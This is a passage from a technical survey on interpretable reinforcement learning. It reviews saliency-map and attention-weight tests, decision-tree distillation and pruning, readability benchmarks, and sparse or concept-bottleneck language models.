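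The exceptions are also worth examining. In the 30 states where the agent jumped anyway, it may have had another reason, such as a second enemy, or the explanation may be wrong. The 12 exceptions would be harmless if they were scattered at random, but if they were all the states in which the door was next to the agent, the explanation would have a systematic gap that the 6% figure doesn't show.

Removing one object at a time can also miss a cue that has a substitute. The ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong move almost together, so a policy that could use either one would still play well without the other. The tester would have to remove both to see that they matter.

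The kind of change the tester makes affects what the result means, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A distortion, such as blurring the enemy, alters the pixels but not the game. The network's response is hard to interpret because it may never have processed such an image. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring a symmetrical screen, alters the game but keeps the concept under test. A fat-hand change alters more than the tester intended. For example, moving the agent to another cell also changes its distance to everything else.

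### Saliency maps in Atari games

Researchers seldom run such tests. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the parts of an image that matter to a network. All 46 of these claims treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, for instance that a racing agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and prepares for the next race.

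Only three claims came with a further experiment. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. None of the nine claims based on attention, including the one about trip wires in Space Invaders, had its own test. Mott and colleagues did insert fish, but to test something else. Some claims, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, were too vague to test.

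Atrey and colleagues recommend that every such claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then tested three claims of this form on actor-critic networks, using a reimplementation of the games that let them set the state directly. For every state they made three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring small areas and on masking whole objects.

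The best-known claim concerns Breakout, where agents often cut a tunnel through a wall of bricks so the ball can bounce around behind it. The tunnel is bright on the map, which suggests the agent recognises an unfinished tunnel and aims for it. If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the spot faded on moves to the left and grew stronger on moves to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return.

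This result is good evidence that the agent doesn't aim at tunnels in general, but the agent might still aim at tunnels on one side of the screen. Atrey and colleagues measured the map rather than where the ball went, so their result is stronger evidence about the map than about the agent's aim.

In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its place along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop varied with the change. The score's brightness hardly differed from normal play. Across all the changes and the three kinds of saliency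 map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was never above 0.29.

The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but nobody could have worked out from it which changes would do the most harm or what the agent used the score for.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the maps as they approach, because the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby ones. In the blur-based maps, which are the most instructive here, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 over 1,000 recorded frames. Atrey and colleagues describe this as no correlation, which seems too strong. When they moved the enemies themselves, the pattern disappeared for four of the five and was weak for the other. Distance and brightness had probably varied together in the recorded frames for some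 other reason, so watching the agent play was not enough to test the claim.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. They also warn that their method would not work well when applied repeatedly to an agent with memory, because the agent carries information from each altered state to the next.

A map can suggest a correct hypothesis, though. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong: the normal game, one with a second ball that earned no points, and one with a second ball that also earned points. They used relevance maps, another kind of post-hoc heat map, to measure how much each ball mattered to the agent. Then they sent both balls towards the agent at the same time, too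 far apart for it to reach both.

Agents tended to go for the ball with more weight on the map. The maps had also indicated that agents still gave some weight to the worthless ball, and these agents did sometimes go for it. The comparison is between agents, many of them trained on different games, so it is better evidence about an agent's general preferences than about why it made a single move.

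### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the idea that attention weights are a safer guide than saliency maps because the network itself uses them. They studied networks that process text, for example to judge whether a film review is positive. They argued that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

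Neither held reliably. For film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting the word was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for other weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the network put a high weight on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

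This can happen when earlier layers have already mixed information about the entities. In a simplified version of the ten-cell row, each entity's message to the agent is one number in favour of jumping. If the enemy's message is 1 and the others are 0, weights of 0.67 on the enemy, 0.24 on the key and 0.09 on the door give 0.67, and swapping the enemy's weight with the door's gives 0.09. After mixing, the three messages might instead be 0.90, 0.88 and 0.89, and either set of weights gives about 0.89.

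Jain and Wallace's networks mixed their inputs, because a recurrent layer passed information between words before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network without the recurrent layer, the correlation between attention weights and gradients for film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network computes its attention weights with a part trained together with the rest of the network, so it can't adopt any weights someone picks for it. They also held that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make it false.

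Their experiments narrowed the dispute. On two sets of news texts, networks that weighted every word equally did almost as well as networks with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one set, where 1 is perfect). Changing the weights could hardly affect performance on such tasks, so these tasks were poor tests of the question. The researchers also gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On the task of detecting diabetes from medical notes, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones, which suggests that the learned weights contained information about which words matter.

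Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the attention weights could not differ from the originals as much as those Jain and Wallace chose separately for each text. With the new networks' weights, the simple network scored only 0.503 on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such networks should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful explanation.

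Both sides agree that alternative weights exist but disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. A tester can partly avoid this question by changing the game instead of the weights. If the tester removes the enemy, the network computes new weights as usual, and the tester sees what the agent would have done without the enemy.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020) later explained some of the failures in *Staying True to Your Word*. They found that in ordinary recurrent networks, the vector for almost any single word was enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. They added a penalty that kept each word's vector close to its original input. On film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 13 points out of 100 without the penalty and by 43 with it. The penalty reduced normal performance by about one point. They call their method a step forward but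 by no means foolproof.

A weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an input counted for or against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the network became less confident. In 28% to 40% of cases across three datasets, it became more confident, so the input had counted against the answer. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which does have a sign, this happened in only 2% to 6% of cases. The problem grew worse as they added layers.

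*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to produce more faithful heat maps. It calculates these "attention" maps from gradients, not attention weights, and uses outlines of the relevant objects to push the maps onto those objects during training. To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues erased pixels from the image, starting with the brightest on the heat map, and measured how quickly an image classifier lost confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller than for a rival method with less accurate outlines, so the bright pixels mattered more to the decision.

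Hundal and colleagues also trained agents for four scenarios in the video game Doom. The maps lined up better with the relevant objects, but the agents' returns were not reliably higher. They skipped the erasing test for these agents, arguing that an agent's output may depend on future states. That is a fair objection to judging one frame by its effect on the return, but a tester could still check whether erasing pixels changes the probabilities of the next action.

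### Which objections apply to a bottleneck

The objections affect Mott and colleagues' agent and Tang and colleagues' agent differently. The first sums features that earlier layers have already mixed. The second cuts the raw image into patches and passes on only the positions of ten of them.

| Objection | Weighted sum of mixed features | Hard selection from the raw image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other weights could give the same output | Applies | Does not apply to the contents of discarded patches, but a selected patch may still make no difference |
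| A location contains information from elsewhere | Applies | Does not apply to a patch, though the choice of patches depends on the whole image |
| A high weight can count for or against an action | Applies | Applies to every selected patch |
| The learned weights may be unnecessary | Applies until someone tests equal weights | Applies until someone tests random patches |

Jain and Wallace make an exception for hard attention, and describe the selected inputs as responsible for the output by construction. This goes too far, because a policy can ignore some of the selected inputs.

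The shuffling test is easy to adapt to a soft bottleneck. The tester would freeze the agent's memory in each of 200 states, shuffle the attention weights, and count how often the most probable action changes. If the action rarely changed, the bright spots on the attention map would be a poor explanation of the agent's moves, even though everything the agent sees passes through the bottleneck.

### Tests for each kind of network

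For rules extracted from a trained network, the basic measure is agreement, the share of states in which the rules and the network choose the same action. As in VIPER, the tester should include states reached when the rules are in control, as well as those the network visits.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the rules and the network agree in 190 of 200 states, or 95%. If the network goes right in 170 of the 200, the rule "always go right" would agree with it 85% of the time. And if all ten disagreements occur among the 20 states with an enemy in the next cell, where a mistake ends the episode, agreement in those states is only 50%. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for each action and for dangerous states.

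Agreement also doesn't show that the rules and the network use the same information, which was Rudin's objection to the simpler model of COMPAS. The five-step test helps check this. If the tester removes the enemy and the rules switch from jumping to going right, the network should switch too. Rules that agree with the network in normal states but not in altered ones probably rely on different cues from the network.

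When the rules are the policy, as in NUDGE, there is no separate network to compare them with. The tester should still compare the printed rules with the version that runs, since the printed one may omit weights and less important rules. Neither comparison checks whether a fact such as closeby(agent, enemy1) is true, so the predicates need a separate test against labelled examples.

A policy built from modules can be tested by swapping one module for another. In a network that Kuo and colleagues wired from a formula, replacing the "key" module with the "door" module should send the agent to the door. The test needs states where going to the key and going to the door require different moves. In cell 2 of the row, the key and the door are both to the agent's right, so even a perfect swap would not change its next move. If the agent is in cell 7 without the key, the key is on its left and the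 door is on its right, so the swap should reverse its direction.

Removing a module is a rougher test, because setting its output to zero may give the rest of the network a signal it never received in training. The agent could then fail regardless of what the module does. Replacing the output with one the same module produced in another state partly avoids this problem. If the policy switches between skills, the tester can put one skill in control and watch how the agent behaves.

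In a relational network, the tester can delete an edge and rerun the network. But attention weights usually have to sum to 1, so deleting the agent's edge to the enemy would change weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The agent might then go right because the key's message has three times the weight, not because the enemy's message is missing. To separate these effects, the tester can keep the enemy's weight and replace its message with an average one. It also helps to delete an edge of similar weight that the explanation leaves out, which is the equivalent of step 3.

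Value terms are predictions, so the tester can compare them with the rewards the agent actually receives. From each of 200 states, the agent takes the action in question and then follows its trained policy without exploring, while the tester adds up the discounted rewards of each type. If the game is random, this takes several runs per state.

This check has to compare each term separately, because errors in the terms can cancel out in the total. Suppose the heads predict 5 for progress and −6 for damage when the agent goes right, and it actually collects 1 and −2. Both terms are wrong by 4, but the predicted total of −1 is exactly right. The agent would still have used those terms to choose its action, but they would be a bad forecast, like the damage to friends that Anderson and colleagues' agent predicted.

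### Making the game easier

The last step of the test, which uses unfamiliar states, can be hard to interpret. If an agent fails in a harder game, the game may just be too hard for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. They built more than 224 variations of 33 games by changing values in the console's memory while the game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts. Other variations changed only colours, or shifted the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

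To check that people find the variations manageable, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for 15 more, and then play a variation. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They were lower in the other two, whose variations are not obviously easier than the originals. The drop was slight in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police who constantly chase the player, and clear in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

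The trained agents mostly got worse. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost more. Over a broader set of 17 games, every kind of agent scored lower, although IMPALA's average was still above the human reference score.

Agents that received a list of objects were hardly affected by new colours but often failed when the game changed. SCoBots, which choose their actions with a decision tree over named concepts, had the smallest overall loss, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. A readable policy can rely on the wrong cues too, as the Pong agent and some of the NEXUS agents did.

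The 15-game comparison exaggerates how common such failures are, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations in which most agents were already known to do worse. It is still strong evidence that a high score doesn't show that an agent plays for the reasons a person would assume. Someone who explained that a Freeway agent waits for a gap in the traffic would expect it to have no trouble with parked cars. If the agent fails to cross, that explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

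However, a lower score doesn't show which cue the agent was using. Stopping the cars removes their movement, changes which positions they can be in and produces screens the network has never seen. Any of these could have lowered the score. Hiding the opponent in Pong was more informative because it changed only one thing, and the agent's decision tree had already suggested what to hide.

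## Measuring readability and what it costs

An explanation can be completely faithful and still be too long to use. One of the blackjack programs that Neural DNF-MT produced has 201 rules for action probabilities. Because the program itself selects the moves, it is an accurate explanation of them, but few people could use it to work out a move during a game. Researchers therefore also measure how hard a policy is to read and how much return they gave up to make it readable.

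### Counting rules and tests

The simplest measures are counts, such as the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, the depth of a tree or the length of a program. Some counts describe a whole model and others a single decision, a distinction Lipton drew for trees. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the second kind, measuring a tree by the average number of true-or-false tests it takes to reach an answer.

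Reading a whole decision tree can take much more work than following it for one move. A balanced tree with 31 nodes, the size of VIPER's tree for simplified Pong, reaches an action after four tests. A balanced tree with 769 nodes, the size of VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, needs eight or nine. The larger tree has about 25 times as many nodes but needs only about twice as many tests per move. Its size may not matter to someone who wants to predict the next move, but someone looking for a fault anywhere in the policy has to read the whole tree.

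The average path length also depends on which states researchers include. A tree that handles common situations near the top and emergencies far down will look simple when they measure it on ordinary play.

Lunar Lander, where the agent receives eight numbers and has four actions, illustrates Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a small network. A network with two hidden layers of four units has 76 weights and biases. A tree with 256 leaves has 255 tests, each with its own input and threshold, so it takes much longer to read. But choosing one move takes only eight comparisons in a balanced tree of that size, compared with 64 multiplications in the network. The tree also has an advantage that these counts don't measure, since each test means something by itself, such as "the rocket is below this height", while a single weight in the network means little without the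 others.

There is no agreed limit on how complex a model a person can simulate. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes a limit of a depth-two tree with four leaves, or a linear formula with two variables, and excludes all neural networks. By that standard, even VIPER's 31-node tree is too big. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) accepts a network with a single unit but excludes long lists of simple rules. Lipton argues that the limits of human cognition narrow the answer to within a few orders of magnitude, but that range is too wide to help choose between 30 rules and 300.

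The direct way to measure a policy's readability is to show people the policy and a state, ask what the agent will do, and record how often they are right and how long they take. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over to other people or other tasks. But they can show that more explanation isn't always better, as the study of value bars and saliency maps did.

### The 2025 distillation benchmark

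In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure readability without human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

They distilled trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of simpler policy: linear formulas, five sizes of decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree (whose tests compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold) and four sizes of small network. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with ready-made object lists. Repeating the distillation with different methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies, but only about 400 were for Atari.

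A policy's run time and code size both depend on its implementation. A complicated policy can take up one line if it calls a software library, and libraries run some kinds of model much faster than others. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, in which each sum and comparison appears separately and runs in order. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored almost the same even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

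After unfolding, trees were faster than small networks. This fits earlier studies, cited by Kohler and colleagues, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations. By size, however, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had suggested. Kohler and colleagues take this agreement with earlier work as support for their measures, but the support is fairly weak. Speed favoured trees and size sometimes favoured networks, so some agreement was likely.

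Neither measure accounts for what the symbols mean. Replacing a variable name such as "enemy_distance" with "s3" makes a program smaller and no slower, so its score improves even though it is harder to read.

Making a policy more readable did not always lower its return. On the classic control problems, the simpler policies almost always matched the return of the networks they imitated. In Lunar Lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing return, and a small network offered the best trade-off. In Pong, a tree offered the best trade-off, and only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. But on the robots and the Atari games, the simpler policies earned less return on average than the original networks.

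None of them reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest. Its object list has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs predicted how long a good policy took to choose an action far better than any other task property they examined.

The Lunar Lander result is not evidence that ordinary policy networks are readable, because the largest networks among the simpler policies were only 16 × 16. Kohler and colleagues also timed a solver that checked whether these small networks could ever choose certain actions in certain states. The solving time rose exponentially as the networks became less readable by either measure, so a compact policy makes formal checks faster even if nobody reads it.

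### Pruning with a limit on lost return

A distilled tree often has branches that hardly affect the return. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove such branches gradually:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent's decisions pass through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighbouring branches that now lead to the same action.
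3. Run the new tree and keep it only if its average return stays above a limit.
4. If it falls below the limit, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The process ends when no further cut passes. It records every accepted cut, so a reader can trace how the long tree became the short one.

Ringer and Tokic call the third step a non-inferiority test. The limit for each new tree is

min(max(previous return − allowed loss, floor), ceiling)

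Suppose the original tree earns 200, each step may lose 5% of that, and the floor is 80%. The first cut has to leave a return of at least 190. If the new tree earns 191, the limit for the next one is 181, and so on until the floor of 160 stops the decline. Small losses can therefore add up to 20%. The ceiling is 190, so if a cut happens to raise the return to 230, the next tree still needs only 190 and not 220. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix combines the limits differently and would let the return sink below the floor.)

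In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and an average return of 236.5. The return dropped to 137.9 at 116 leaves but rose to 206.4 at 32, so a designer who stopped shrinking the tree at the first big drop would have missed a smaller tree with a higher return.

In medicine, a non-inferiority trial has to rule out a loss larger than an agreed margin. Ringer and Tokic compare only averages, without confidence intervals, and the returns vary a lot, by ±95.5 for the tree with 1,024 leaves and ±91.0 for the one with 32. Suppose these are standard deviations over 100 episodes each, and the margin is 20%, or 47 points. The average loss of 30 points is within the margin, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 56, so the smaller tree would fail the non-inferiority test.

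Some cuts will also pass by luck when many are tested on noisy returns, so the final tree needs to be evaluated on new episodes not used for pruning. Kohler and colleagues took this precaution by running each selected policy for another 100 episodes.

The average return can also hide rare disasters. The method tries cutting the least-visited nodes first, and these may include a branch for an emergency that occurs in one episode in a thousand. If the agent lost that episode's entire return without the branch, the average would fall by only about 0.1%, and the method would probably accept the cut.

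Some policies had already lost far more before any pruning, when Ringer and Tokic distilled the networks into trees.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They suggest that the Lunar Lander network had overfitted, but they didn't test this. "Solved" can also be a misleading standard. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, as solved at 3,000 points, so a readable policy could solve it with a third of the network's return on this task.

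### When neither policy dominates

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here is an invented example:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 90 | 84 |
| Number of rules | 24 | 6 |
| Conditions in all the rules together | 48 | 60 |

Neither policy dominates, because A has a higher return and B has fewer rules. If B also had a return of 90, it would dominate A. If the task requires a return of at least 88, the designer has to use A. If an operator has to memorize the rules, B is probably the only option. To combine the two measures into one score, the designer has to decide how much return a shorter policy is worth. A has 18 more rules and a return 6 points higher, so B scores higher if avoiding one rule is worth more than a third of a point.

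But A's rules have two conditions each, and B's have ten. A dominates B when they are compared by return and number of conditions. Someone who picks the measure of readability after seeing the results can therefore choose which policy wins, so researchers should choose the measure in advance.

The returns are also estimates. If each has a standard error of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14, so B might be just as good as A.

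### The costs and the gains

Making a policy interpretable can reduce its return by anywhere from nothing to almost all of it. Decision trees lost very little return in CartPole but more than half in Walker2d. Rounding soft rules did no harm in some tasks, but in others it severely reduced performance from certain starting positions. An attention bottleneck left one agent barely able to play several Atari games.

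Readable designs can also be harder to train. In *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, Graf and Emami (2024) trained a soft decision tree to control the air conditioning in a simulated house, where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. Sharp yes-or-no tests made gradient descent unstable, while smoother tests made the tree harder to read. Starting from a human-written rule helped, but large early updates sometimes moved the tree away from that rule and erased the advantage. Pruning adds computing time because every proposed cut requires new episodes.

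People also have to supply knowledge to these systems. In their experiments with Logical Neural Networks, Graf and Emami had to define "cold" in terms of the simulator's temperature reading and write templates for the rules. Many of the game-playing agents depend on ready-made lists of objects.

If people know enough to supply all this, they may not need a learned policy. The best controller overall in the simulated house was a hand-written three-line rule, which cooled the house before the expensive hours and effectively turned the air conditioning off during them. The rule did badly in cool months, when the house didn't need cooling in advance. Graf and Emami think it did best overall only because the problem was simple.

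Some tasks don't fit a design at all, such as mazes for an agent that receives only a list of objects, or Rovers for a value function limited to two variables. No policy in Kohler and colleagues' benchmark solved Seaquest, but the reason is less clear, since better training or larger trees might have helped.

Some interpretable designs need far fewer parameters than ordinary networks. The agent that votes for image patches has less than a hundredth as many as an ordinary network for the same racing task, although its small size doesn't make its recurrent controller readable.

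There is stronger evidence that readable agents are easier to edit, for example from the Pong agent's list of objects and the door-opening agent's rules. Better transfer to new situations is also a common claim, but it is harder to establish because the readable agent often has better inputs than the agent it is compared with.

### Fair and confounded comparisons

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examines four earlier papers that found that policies written as programs coped much better with new situations than neural policies did. Rajabpour and colleagues asked whether the neural policies would do as well if they had the same advantages.

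Earlier researchers found that programs could finish new tracks in a car-racing simulator on which neural policies crashed, but the programs also drove more slowly. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed and trained 30 neural networks on one track. Thirteen learned to complete it, and of these, 76% also finished one new track and 69% finished another. On a harder track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four could then finish two other tracks. Cautious driving therefore explains much of the programs' advantage, though most of the cautious networks never learned to complete their training track.

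In Karel, a grid world with a robot that moves markers, the programs could sense only the cells around the robot, while a convolutional network saw the whole grid. The full view gave the network many irrelevant details to learn from. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network that received only the nearby cells and the robot's last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 × 12, it scored perfectly on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks. The programs scored perfectly in two, and the convolutional network never scored above 0.01 out of 1. A recurrent network with the same narrow view also did badly, so the inputs don't fully explain the difference.

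Results were mixed in a task where a car must leave a parking space. When the spaces were tighter than those in training, the neural policies' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions, but none of the 15 neural policies did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that tests should include tasks that suit programs, such as those needing an organised memory. In an open maze without walls to follow, a language model wrote a program that searches systematically and keeps a queue of places to explore. The program solved mazes of every size they tried, while a recurrent network averaged about 0.1 out of 1. But this comparison is confounded too, because this standard algorithm was very probably in the language model's training data, and it assumes that the agent can jump between distant parts of the maze.

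The same question applies to the other agents.

| Comparison | Extra help for the more readable agent | What the result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention against convolution in Box-World | None, both saw the same image | A fair test of the architecture |
| Sparse against ordinary attention on new game levels | None | A fair test of sparse attention |
| NEXUS against an ordinary Q-learning network | Rules and rewards based on the games' manuals | The whole package, not the separate skills alone |
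| SCoBots against convolutional agents | A nearly perfect list of objects | The list and the design together |
| NUDGE when the rule for edible fish changed | A person replaced the predicate | Editing, not transfer |
| Graf and Emami's controllers | Two or four relevant inputs instead of 26 | Very little about the kind of policy |

The fairest test gives both agents the same observations, rewards and amount of tuning. Comparing complete systems can still be useful, since a designer may have a list of objects available, but such a comparison doesn't show that readability itself improved performance.

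### Readability in large language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from small games, planning problems and simulated robots, but the most capable agents of 2026 are large language models. When such a model acts as an agent, it is a policy network that maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can list the objects and predicates for everything it might have to do, so researchers have tried other ways to build in structure.

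In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units frozen at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. It detects the opening mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies that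 information to the place where the text should end.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to determine how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake, which is good evidence that the explanation was correct.

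Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues haven't found a way to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

A small circuit may also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Freezing the rest of a network can evidently create a behaviour that the full network doesn't have. Drori attributes this to the circuit search, not the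 sparse training. He warns against judging circuits only by their size and accuracy, and the same applies to judging a pruned tree only by its leaf count and return.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, the rule must account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

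A much less demanding approach leaves most of the network unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. A concept bottleneck with more than 33,000 named concepts sits between the main network and the output, and accounts for 4% of the parameters. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of a possible next token, so a person can read its exact contribution or change it to steer the output.

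Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed in other ways, such as their training data. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. The layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

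However, only a small part of the model is readable. Some of the information reaches the output through a channel without named concepts, and the main network that activates the concepts is as opaque as before. If the model deleted a file, a person might see which concepts made the word "delete" more likely, but not how the network arrived at them.
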